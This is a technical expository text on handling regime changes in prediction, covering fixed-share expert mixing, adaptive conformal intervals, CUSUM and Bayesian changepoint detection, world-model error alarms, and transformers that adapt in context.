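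For a sequence of T observations, the regret of fixed share under log loss is at most

ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/s) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − s)).

The proof uses the fact that fixed share is equivalent to a weighted average over every possible sequence of experts, as Koolen and de Rooij (2013) explain in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*. The weight of a sequence is its probability if the first expert is chosen uniformly at random and, at each later step, the predictor switches with probability s to a different expert chosen the same way. A sequence with k switches therefore has weight (1/N) · (s/(N − 1))ᵏ · (1 − s)^(T−k−1). The average assigns the data at least this weight times the probability that the sequence assigns them, and taking −ln of the weight gives the bound.

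The regret bound includes ln N for finding the first good expert. Each switch adds ln(N − 1) for finding out which expert is now best and ln(1/s) for finding out when the change happened. Each step without a switch adds about s, because the learner always keeps some weight on experts that are currently wrong. In the running example, with 200 observations and s = 0.01, the bound is 7.3, while the standard method's regret is about 450.

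If we set s to the true frequency of switches, k/(T − 1), each switch adds at most ln(N − 1) + ln((T − 1)/k) + 1 to the loss. With ten experts and one switch per 100 observations, that is about 7.8. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the jump or on how badly the new expert did in the old regime, but the benefit of switching grows with the jump. When the mean jumps by 3, the right expert saves 4.5 per observation and makes up for the added loss within two observations. When it jumps by 0.3, the right expert saves only 0.045 per observation and would need about 173 observations. If regimes last 100 observations, the bound doesn't justify following such a small jump.

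The guarantee also holds separately for each regime. Adamskiy and colleagues calculated the exact worst-case regret of fixed share on any interval that starts after the first observation. Over the n observations after a change point, it is ln(N − 1) + ln(1/s) + (n − 1) ln(1/(1 − s)). With two experts and s = 0.01, this comes to 5.1 over 50 observations, or about 0.1 per observation. They also proved that for any algorithm, there is a version of fixed share, possibly with s varying over time, whose worst-case regret is at least as low on every interval.

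In practice nobody knows the frequency of switches in advance, and a wrong guess raises the bound with every observation. If one observation in 100 brings a switch, setting s ten times too high raises the bound by 7.1 per 100 observations, which almost doubles the amount added by a switch between ten experts. Setting s ten times too low raises it by only 1.4. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that reduce the switching rate over time or learn it from the data.

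Log loss also makes the result unusually strong. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives a bound for any loss between 0 and 1. Its algorithm multiplies each loss by a learning rate η before updating the weights. Each switch then adds ln(N/s)/η to the regret bound, and each round adds η/8. A higher learning rate therefore reduces the regret added by switches but increases the regret added during stable periods, much like a higher gain. With ten experts, nine switches in 10,000 rounds and the best settings, the regret is at most about 715, or 0.07 per round.

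All these bounds compare the learner only with its own experts. If the mean jumps to 7 and the only experts predict 0 and 3, the learner can have low regret and still make large errors. One remedy is to include experts that themselves adapt, such as exponential averages with different gains.

*Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to large pretrained forecasting models. Its system, ORCA, trains a small linear model to correct a frozen model's forecasts, then mixes the original and corrected forecasts using weights that depend on an exponential average of each one's recent errors. Across eight datasets and five frozen models, squared error fell by 6.3% on average, and the largest increase for any pair of model and dataset was 3.3%. On six of the datasets, the average improvement was 6.5% with mixing, 5.2% without it, and 3.8% when the system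 picked whichever forecast had done better recently. The tests did not focus on abrupt changes, which the researchers left to future work. The linear model retrains only once per forecast horizon, which can be 336 steps, so it may respond slowly to a jump.

### Intervals that correct their own coverage

A predictor can also respond to a change by widening its prediction intervals. To build a 90% interval, conformal prediction finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed and extends the interval that far above and below the forecast. The interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A regime change breaks this condition, and coverage can collapse, as it did for the frozen predictor in the running example.

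Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a feedback rule. Let r be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let rₜ be an adjustable rate that starts at r. At time t, the method uses the error size that a fraction 1 − rₜ of past errors did not exceed. It then makes the update

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γ(r − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. Each miss lowers rₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

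The guarantee is that after any T observations,

|misses/T − r| ≤ (max(r₁, 1 − r₁) + γ)/(γT).

This result holds for every sequence of data, because rₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once rₜ drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome is a hit and rₜ rises. Once rₜ passes 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and rₜ falls. The sum of the updates is therefore bounded, and dividing it by γT gives the result.

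With these settings the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 observations to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. Over the first 200 observations, the method could miss every time without violating the bound.

In the running example, suppose the frozen predictor keeps predicting 0 and the method keeps using errors from the old regime to set its interval widths. About 25 observations after the jump, rₜ has fallen from 0.1 to around 0.01, but the interval contains only a third of outcomes. To cover 90%, it would have to extend to ±4.28, which corresponds to an rₜ of about 0.00002. That is far smaller than a single step of rₜ, so rₜ keeps moving back and forth around zero. The method reaches 90% coverage in the long run, but by a rough calculation about three in four of its intervals are infinitely wide.

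Much of this failure comes from the frozen predictor and its old errors. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the predictor on recent data. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes another way to speed up recovery, by changing how the method calculates past errors and builds its intervals. The long-run guarantee stays the same because it depends only on the record of hits and misses, so it doesn't measure how quickly a method recovers.

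Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock volatility, using a standard model refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They show four stocks, chosen from twelve because ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage of the ordinary intervals fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. However, Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500-day windows, and ten misses in a row lower a 500-day average by less than two percentage points. The test therefore shows good coverage over years, but it could have missed a two-week failure.

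The step size γ involves the same trade-off as the gain. Under simplifying assumptions, Gibbs and Candès bound the average squared gap between the true miss rate and the target by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as γ grows and one that grows with it. The best γ is √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the ideal value of rₜ. If the ideal value jumps by 0.1 about once every 8,000 observations, the best γ is 0.005, and if it jumps by that much once every 80, the best γ is 0.05. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a later method that does not require knowing the size of the shifts in advance. It also gives a bound on the method's coverage over shorter periods, if coverage varies smoothly with rₜ.

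Feedback of this kind makes intervals less consistent in stable periods. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies a variant that adjusts the width of the interval directly. With a constant step size, the width changes after every observation, so the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating even if the process never changes. Perfect 90% intervals would miss about 100,000 times in a million observations, with a standard deviation of 300. With the settings above, the guarantee of Gibbs and Candès requires the number of misses to be within 181 of 100,000. To stay within that limit, a method must sometimes change intervals that were already correct.

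Gui and colleagues found that if the allowed gap between the long-run miss rate and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the limit on any data and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. A tighter limit, such as the 1/T of adaptive conformal inference, makes this impossible. Their method uses ordinary conformal intervals unless the next hit or miss could break the limit, in which case it gives an interval that contains either everything or nothing. But the ordinary intervals give equal weight to all past errors, so they adapt slowly after a regime change. Until they adapt, the method can stay within its limit only by giving some intervals that contain everything.

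## Detecting that the regime has changed

A change detector lets a predictor keep its long memory until it signals a change, but noise sometimes triggers a false alarm. A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but reacts later to real changes.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The standard method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs two probability densities, f₀ for observations in the old regime and f₁ for observations in the new one. Each observation y contributes the logarithm of their ratio, which is positive if y is more probable under the new regime. In the running example, where the mean jumps from 0 to 3 and the noise has variance 1, this is

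ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y)) = y²/2 − (y − 3)²/2 = 3y − 4.5.

On average, an observation from the old regime contributes −4.5 and one from the new regime +4.5. The detector keeps a score W, which starts at 0. After each observation it makes the update

W ← max(0, W + 3y − 4.5),

and it raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Like the minimum weight in fixed share, the reset to zero stops evidence against a change from building up, so W stays near zero however long the old regime lasts. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, W is also the total evidence for a change at whichever past moment makes that total largest, so the detector does not need to know when the change happened.

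A threshold of b keeps false alarms at least e^b observations apart on average. For an interval of 10,000 observations, b is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The score rises by an average of 4.5 per observation after the change, so it reaches this threshold in roughly two observations. If the first three values after the change are 3.4, 2.1 and 3.8, the score rises from 0 to 5.7, 7.5 and then 14.4, and the alarm goes off at the third value.

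Adding up evidence helps most when the change is small. A Shewhart chart, an older method from factory quality control, tests each observation separately. Its alarm threshold would have to be 3.72 to keep false alarms 10,000 observations apart. It would still detect a jump of 3 after about four observations, but a jump of 0.5 would take about 1,550, compared with about 74 for CUSUM.

### What sets the delay

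The average evidence per observation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the regimes,

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(y) ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y)) dy.

For two normal distributions with the same variance, it is the squared jump divided by twice the variance. That gives 4.5 for a jump of 3 and 0.125 for a jump of 0.5. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, then

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀).

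When γ is large, no detector can have a shorter average delay than this, and CUSUM matches it. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the delay is logarithmic in γ because the false-alarm interval grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. Raising the interval from 10,000 to a million observations adds one observation to the delay for a jump of 3 and 37 for a jump of 0.5.

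The same divergence is the extra log loss per observation of a predictor that still uses the old regime's distribution. Multiplying it by the delay gives ln γ, so waiting for the alarm adds about 9.2 to the total log loss whatever the size of the jump. A smaller jump takes longer to detect but adds proportionally less loss per observation.

Individual delays vary a lot around the average. Xie and colleagues plot a series whose mean rises by only 0.1, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 observations, although the average delay at that threshold is around 200 by a rough calculation. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm well before the change.

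The formula also assumes that we know f₁. Suppose we design the detector for a jump of 3, but the mean rises by only 1. Each new observation then contributes 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 on average, and the score keeps falling back to zero. In general, the score rises on average only when the jump is more than half the size the detector was designed for. Designing for the smallest jump that matters is safer, because a detector designed for a jump of 0.5 still detects a jump of 3 after about seven observations.

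With complicated data, the loss from not knowing the densities can be much larger. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the point where a language model starts to make things up as a change point in 33 measurements of its output. The formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens (pieces of words) if the detector may raise one false alarm per 100 tokens. CUSUM with normal distributions fitted to the measurements took 41 tokens. Trained recurrent networks took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With missed cases included, their delay was 56 to 66 tokens, much longer than the average made-up passage, which lasts about 11.

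### A probability for every possible change point

CUSUM raises an alarm but does not give a forecast. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) derives a method that does both. It maintains a probability distribution over the run length rₜ, the number of observations since the last change point.

Write y₁:ₜ for all observations up to time t. Summing over the previous run length and applying the product rule gives

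P(rₜ, y₁:ₜ) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) · P(yₜ | rₜ₋₁, y₁:ₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ₋₁, y₁:ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over rₜ₋₁. This step assumes that the chance of a change depends only on how long the regime has lasted. The last factor is the result from the previous step, so the method needs only the other two.

The first factor comes from the hazard rate H, the probability that a regime ends now, given that it has lasted this long. If changes arrive at random, once per 100 observations on average, H is always 0.01. The second factor is the predictive probability πᵣ. It is the probability density that a model fitted only to the last r observations gave to yₜ, since data from before the change point are assumed to be irrelevant. A run can only grow by one or end, so the recursion splits into two cases:

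P(rₜ = r + 1, y₁:ₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, y₁:ₜ₋₁) · πᵣ · (1 − H)

P(rₜ = 0, y₁:ₜ) = Σᵣ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, y₁:ₜ₋₁) · πᵣ · H

Dividing by the total over all run lengths turns these values into probabilities. The forecast is then an average over run lengths,

P(yₜ₊₁ | y₁:ₜ) = Σᵣ P(yₜ₊₁ | rₜ = r, y₁:ₜ) · P(rₜ = r | y₁:ₜ).

A run length of 0 means that the next observation will be the first of a new regime. With a constant hazard rate H, the probability of a run length of 0 is always H, whatever the data. An alarm should therefore use the probability that the run length is small, for instance below five.

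In the running example, let H be 0.01 and suppose that the mean of a new regime is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 3. If the first two observations after the jump are both 3, the probability of a recent change rises to about 15% after the first and about 90% after the second. The forecast moves from 0 to about 0.4 and then to about 2.5. An exponential average would need a gain of about 0.6 to move that far in two steps, which would give it an excess error of 0.43 in stable periods. If the second observation is 0 instead, the probability that the first one began a new regime drops to about 2%, so the method in effect treats the 3 as an outlier.

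Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where jumps in the mean correspond to new layers of rock. The predicted uncertainty grew just after each change because the new run contained little data. The computation per step grows with the length of the series, but dropping very improbable run lengths keeps it manageable. The method needs a probability model of the data within a regime and a hazard rate, but a transformer trained on many sequences with changes can learn a similar averaging from examples.

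### Prediction error as an alarm

A learned model's prediction error should rise when its surroundings stop behaving as they did in training, so it can substitute for the probability density of a robot's camera images, which nobody can write down. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) tested this in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* with DreamerV3, a system that learns to control a robot with the help of a world model. The world model is a network that predicts the robot's next observation and reward, given its actions. After training, they kept the world model running. At each step it predicted the next 16 steps, and they later averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and what actually happened.

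In one simulation, a walking figure moved normally for 500 steps, and then gravity increased by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up, and the prediction error rose with each fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when the gear ratio of its elbow tripled. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick also produced a clear peak in the error. The hit was a brief disturbance rather than a regime change, and the error soon returned to its earlier level.

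The robot arm also shows why choosing a threshold is hard. The error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball, before anything had gone wrong. A threshold on the overall error low enough to catch the faulty elbow would also have triggered false alarms during normal operation. The errors in the elbow's rotation and in the predicted reward were better signals. Domberg and Schildbach report that noise in the overall error hid some other changes, though these were often visible in single variables. They give no false-alarm rates or detection delays, so their experiments show that the signal exists but not how reliable an alarm based on it would be.

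Later systems use such an alarm to trigger learning. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) found that a simple threshold was enough because the errors of its fully trained model stayed mostly flat. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), the system responds to the alarm by discarding stored experience from before the change but keeping its representation. It recovered faster than both a system that simply kept training and one that started a fresh model of the dynamics, but the comparison covered only two kinds of change, with three runs each.

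An alarm for regime changes has to compare predictions with real observations, because a model's own uncertainty can fall while its errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer-style world models from unfamiliar states and let them predict 50 steps without new observations. They measured uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagreed. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the errors in the predicted body positions grew. The predictions had moved towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree.

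### Drift that stays below the threshold

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studies gradual change. Hong trained agents to control four simulated walking robots, along with a small world model for each. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount ε per step for the remaining 700. Hong tested three kinds of detector at 16 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes per condition. One flagged a sustained rise in the prediction error, another flagged a rise in its variance, and the third flagged values above the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors.

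The share of episodes with an alarm rose from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ε. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector. For the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, it lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 depending on the detector's settings, and for the one-legged Hopper, between 0.007 and 0.012. Larger world models predicted better but did not detect slower drift, because the main detector measured each error relative to the normal variation of the same model's errors.

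The length of the test probably explains part of this threshold. At ε = 0.001, the readings are off by 0.7 after 700 steps. A slower drift would take longer to become that large, but might well set off the alarm eventually if it continued. So the result does not show that such a drift can grow forever without detection.

Hopper had a more serious problem because the drift made it fall before the detectors had enough data to raise an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none went off. Hopper was already unstable, falling in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift.

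Hong also tested an error that oscillated in a slow wave, and no detector flagged it at any strength. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect periodic drift. However, the wave was much smaller than the growing error. With ε = 0.01, the growing error ends at 7, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The strongest wave, at 0.5, is a fairer test, and the detectors missed that too. Hong argues that the positive and negative halves of the wave cancel out, but this is doubtful because the detectors used squared errors, which cannot cancel.

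### When the labels arrive late

Measuring prediction error requires the true target, which can arrive late, as loan defaults do, or never. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) includes the case where the target is missing for everything the model rejects. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

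Until the labels arrive, a detector has only the inputs, and it cannot detect a pure concept shift from them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. Any statistic that a detector computes from the inputs is a function of x, so if P(x) stays the same, the statistic's distribution does too, whatever happens to P(y|x). The argument also covers a frozen model's confidence, since the model computes it from x. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves, for models that rank stocks, that no combination of such confidence scores can detect a strict concept shift better than chance.

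*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured how late labels affect detection on simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway. A detector that used only inputs missed every concept shift. Oda's method trains two classifiers to tell recent examples from old ones, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and targets. If the targets help, P(y|x) has changed. With immediate labels, the method detected a concept shift after 1,300 examples. When the labels came 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, it took 2,300 or 3,300, so the label delay added to the detection delay. Late labels did not delay the detection of covariate shifts, because that part of the method needs no labels.

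The kind of shift also affects what to do next. On one of Oda's concept-shift streams, retraining after the alarm raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On the covariate-shift stream, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

A long label delay can make an alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Detectors that used no labels gave no reliable signal of the decline. A simple check on precision caught it soon after it began when labels were immediate, but never went off when they arrived a month late. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so the check with delayed labels had very few to use, but the classifier was making worse predictions throughout that time.

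Even with labels, a detector can only find changes that affect the quantity it monitors. Conformal test martingales use a score to monitor whether new examples are unusual compared with earlier ones. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs a very large shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The means of x and y move together, so the relation between them stays the same and a good predictor of y would remain accurate despite the undetected shift. But *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) shows that the same can happen when a selection of handwritten letters replaces digits, and a digit classifier would certainly get the letters wrong.

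### Noise that looks like a change

A single extreme value can set off CUSUM. In the running example, any observation above 4.57 adds more than 9.2 to the score. Such values almost never occur in the old regime if the noise is normal, but many real processes produce outliers much more often. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if f₀ describes the old regime correctly.

Prediction errors often break this assumption. Hong found that CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without any drift, because the world model's errors varied as the robot moved. In Oda's tests, a common detector called DDM, which monitors a classifier's error rate, raised an alarm on 80% of the streams that contained no change. None of the less sensitive settings Oda tried solved the problem. Page–Hinkley, a detector closely related to CUSUM, stopped raising false alarms at a high enough threshold, but it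 then missed every change on one of the concept-shift streams. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), however, DDM raised no alarms in four tests on a model that forecasts cloud-computing workloads, although each test contained a drift. DDM was designed to count a classifier's mistakes, and a forecaster's errors vary continuously.

One remedy is to respond only to surprise that lasts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent with two triggers for adaptation, one of which is failed predictions on more than two consecutive visits to the same state. *Black-Mamba* (2026) accumulates surprise that decays over time, so the effect of a short burst of corrupted data fades while a lasting mismatch builds up. This helped on a stream with corrupted bursts, but on streams that drifted constantly, a model that updated at nearly every step was usually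 slightly more accurate because almost every error contained useful information.

The right response to surprise also depends on its source. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model's surprise to reject readings from faulty sensors, which kept simulated driving agents working under noise. If the road itself had changed, rejecting surprising readings would remove the data the agent needed to adapt.

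### When adaptation hides the change

A model that adapts quickly may recover before a detector has gathered enough evidence. Suppose we apply CUSUM to the errors of an exponential average in the running example. With a gain of 0.5, the average errors after the jump are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. Putting these into 3y − 4.5 gives contributions of 4.5, 0 and −2.25, so the score typically peaks around 4.5, below the threshold of 9.2. With a gain of 0.1, the errors shrink more slowly, and the score passes 9.2 at the third observation.

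*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that learn from each new example and are replaced when their errors rise. On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, Page–Hinkley detected none of the changes when it monitored the forest's errors, but detected 932 when it monitored the errors of a single tree without this replacement mechanism.

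Larger changes can be harder to detect, because the forest adapts to them faster. In tests with a CUSUM detector, Minato and colleagues varied how much the error rate jumped at the change point. The detector found almost none of the changes when the jump was below 11 percentage points, 92% when it was about 33 points, and 4% when it was 50 points. Ordinary updates to the existing trees, rather than replacement of whole trees, accounted for about 98.6% of the lost error signal.

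Removing the forest's replacement mechanism raised detections to 913 of 1,080 changes but lowered accuracy. After the largest shift in a separate test, the forest without it was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. On the simulated financial data, ADWIN, which compares average errors in the older and newer parts of a recent window, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes without requiring the forest to stop adapting. ADWIN did much worse on noisy real data. There, Page–Hinkley raised too many alarms with the adaptive forest, 86 for a single real change, compared with 7 with the single tree. New trees make many mistakes until they have learned enough, and these mistakes triggered false alarms.

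A missed alarm does not worsen the predictions of an adaptive model that has already recovered, but it matters when people need to know about the change for another reason, such as a machine breaking down. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) therefore deliberately delays the adaptation. It corrects the model's errors using an average that excludes the most recent ones, so a new fault stays visible for a while before the correction hides it. A frozen copy can also run alongside the adaptive model, with the copy's errors used only for the alarm.

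## Adapting from context while the weights stay fixed

The adaptive methods described so far follow hand-written rules, such as a gain, a switching rate or an alarm threshold. A transformer can learn such a rule during training and then apply it with fixed weights. This in-context adaptation relies on attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence.

In each layer, an attention head compares the current position with the earlier ones and gives each a score. It turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e^score, and returns the weighted average of the information at those positions. If three positions all score 0, each gets a third of the weight, but if one of them scores 5 instead, it gets about 99%. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. Training fixes the formula for the scores,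 but the scores depend on the input, so the same network can rely on different parts of the context in different sequences.

### A transformer that averages over change points

Dudley and colleagues prove that four such layers are enough to handle a regime change. In their problem, the target follows y = w₁ᵀx + ε up to an unknown change point and y = w₂ᵀx + ε afterwards. If both lists of weights come from a known normal distribution centred on zero, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a Bayesian average,

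ŷ = Σₖ αₖmₖ.

Here k runs over the candidate change points, mₖ is the prediction of a ridge regression fitted only to the pairs after k, and αₖ is the probability that the change happened at k, given the data so far. Bayesian online change-point detection averages over run lengths in much the same way.

The regression for each candidate needs only two sums over the pairs after k, and a third helps to determine how probable the candidate is:

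Aₖ = Σ xxᵀ, bₖ = Σ xy, cₖ = Σ y².

The first layer computes these sums over the whole sequence so far. The construction includes xxᵀ, xy and y² in the input. One attention head gives every position a score of 0, so it returns the plain average of each. The feed-forward network multiplies these averages by the number of pairs to get the sums. That number comes from the positional encoding, which is extra input that marks each position.

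The second layer isolates the data after each candidate. It has one head per candidate, and the head for k gives position k such a high score that it retrieves the running sums there almost exactly. Another head retrieves the sums over all the data. Subtracting the sums at k from these totals leaves the sums over the pairs after k.

The third and fourth layers use no attention. Their feed-forward networks compute

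mₖ = xᵀ(Aₖ + σ²λI)⁻¹bₖ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and 1/λ is the variance of the weights before any data arrive. They also work out how well each candidate explains the data, turn the results into the probabilities αₖ, and add up the weighted predictions.

In the running example, x always equals 1, so Aₖ is the number of values after k and bₖ is their total. Suppose the values are 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 2.9 and 3.2, and we know that the mean changed after one of the first four. The running totals are 0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 2.9 and 6.1. If the change came after the third value, the new regime's total is 6.1 − 0.0 = 6.1 over two values. The table assumes that the noise has variance 1 and that each regime's mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

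| Change after value | Total of later values | Number of later values | Prediction mₖ | Probability αₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 4 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 6.1 | 2 | 2.9 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.9 | 4% |

The weighted prediction is 2.8, whereas the average of all five values is only 1.2.

The probabilities depend on how well one mean explains the values up to k and how well another explains the values after k. The earlier values affect the comparison between candidates because each candidate assigns a different set of values to the old regime. Dudley and colleagues incorrectly leave them out of their formula, arguing that their contribution cancels. In this example, their formula would give 77% to a change after the fourth value and only 22% to a change after the third. The construction still works with the corrected formula, since the running sums retrieved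 for k also describe the data before k.

According to the theorem, for any positive tolerance, some transformer of this design stays within that tolerance of the Bayesian average on every bounded input. The number of layers stays the same, but the second layer needs more heads when the timing of the change is less certain. It needs 12 heads when there are 11 possible change points, but only one when the network is given the exact change point.

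The proof covers a single change between two linear rules and assumes that the change has already happened. More change points would require a deeper or wider network, and nonlinear rules would require different sums. Because the proof sets the weights by hand, it does not show that training would find them or that a trained network's activations contain running sums.

*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) studies training in a simpler network, a single layer of gated linear attention, and under slower change, with the true weights drifting a little at every step. The layer multiplies its accumulated sum by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new pair, so a pair n steps back counts only λⁿ as much as a new one. The paper proves that, for a fixed λ and a suitable starting point, an idealised version of gradient descent brings the network's weights to their best possible values.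 The best λ is usually below 1, so some forgetting helps. But a fixed λ involves the same trade-off as the gain of an exponential average, and the change-point transformer avoids that trade-off.

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses both how closely a transformer can approximate an adaptive method and how much error comes from learning that method from data. It therefore also goes beyond showing that a suitable transformer exists.

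### Training on sequences that contain a change

To test whether ordinary training produces this behaviour, Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on the 30-pair sequences described earlier. Through the positional encoding, one network received no information about the change, one received the range of possible change points, one received the exact change point in advance, and one received it only after the change. They then measured the error at each step on 5,000 new sequences that all changed at step 12.

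At the switch, the network with advance notice had an error near the baseline. It had no data from the new regime, but it did not apply the old rule. The errors of the other three networks rose to almost ten times the baseline. If the two rules were independent draws from the same distribution, applying the old rule would produce only about twice the squared error of predicting zero, so the factor of ten may be specific to this experiment.

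One step later, the network that received notice of the change afterwards had caught up with the one that received it in advance. The other two needed several more observations. They recovered at similar speeds, probably because every training sequence changed between steps 10 and 20, so even the network given no explicit information could learn that range. The errors of the network given the range closely followed those of the exact Bayesian average, so its delay was mostly unavoidable.

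Uncertainty about the timing also raised the error before the change. The network with advance notice could rely fully on the old rule until step 12, while the others had to allow for a change that might already have happened.

Keeping old data is sometimes better than discarding it. In another version of the task, the new weights were roughly the negative of the old ones, so the old pairs still contained information about the new rule. The transformer with advance notice matched a regression designed to use this relationship. Dudley and colleagues found the same agreement with ideal baselines when the network predicted the next state of a linear dynamical system, where each observation depends on the one before.

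They then gave change-point information to a pretrained forecasting model without retraining it. The data were infectious disease records from Thailand from 1980 to 2021, cut into 30-step episodes around changes in government policy. Every version of the model received other episodes as examples and an indicator of whether the policy would push the numbers up or down. Adding the time to or from the policy change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, which covered three steps and so extended into the new regime. The advantage faded as data from the new regime arrived. The 25% therefore measures the benefit of knowing the date in advance, and does not show that the model adapted faster from its context.

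### When old examples keep their influence

Every training sequence in these synthetic experiments contained a switch. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, deliberately left switches out of training. Their 12-layer transformer learned two kinds of function of two inputs, linear and quadratic:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3.

Each training sequence had new function weights but used only one kind of function. In the main test, the network received up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and had to predict another value of the quadratic function.

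Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero once the context held more than two quadratic examples. Linear examples at the start raised the error, and longer runs raised it further. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. Rød and colleagues call this effect context stickiness.

The data contained no noise, so a predictor that allowed for a switch could have recovered almost at once. A few linear examples determine the linear rule, the first quadratic example does not fit it, and two or three more are enough to identify the new function. The network had this information but kept using examples that no longer applied.

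To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose the network fitted a single quadratic function to the whole context by least squares. The linear examples would pull the function's coefficients towards zero, because their targets are positive as often as negative for any given x₁² and x₂². With n₁ linear and n₂ quadratic examples, the fitted coefficients would be about n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of their true size. After 20 examples of each kind, they would still be half their true size, and the squared error would be about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Recovery would be as slow as for an average over all history.

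Nobody has shown that the network computes such a fit, but the model is consistent with one odd result. When the context held very few quadratic examples, including a few linear ones lowered the best network's error. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples favour quadratic functions with small coefficients, much as the penalty in ridge regression does.

The order of training also affected recovery. Rød and colleagues compared three schedules:

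| Schedule | First half of training | Second half of training | Share of training on quadratics | Recovery after linear examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | linear only | quadratic only | 50% | fastest |
| Mixed | linear only | both equally | 25% | intermediate |
| Random | both equally | both equally | 50% | slowest |

After a long run of linear examples, the network trained on the random schedule improved only slightly as it received quadratic examples. A lack of training on quadratic functions cannot explain this, because the random schedule included twice as much of it as the mixed schedule.

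The sequential network probably recovered quickly because it was biased towards the functions it had trained on last, rather than because it was better at responding to changes. When the test switched from quadratic to linear functions instead, its errors were much higher. The second half of its training contained only quadratic functions, and Rød and colleagues interpret the difference as catastrophic forgetting of the linear task. The mixed and random networks performed about equally well in both directions.

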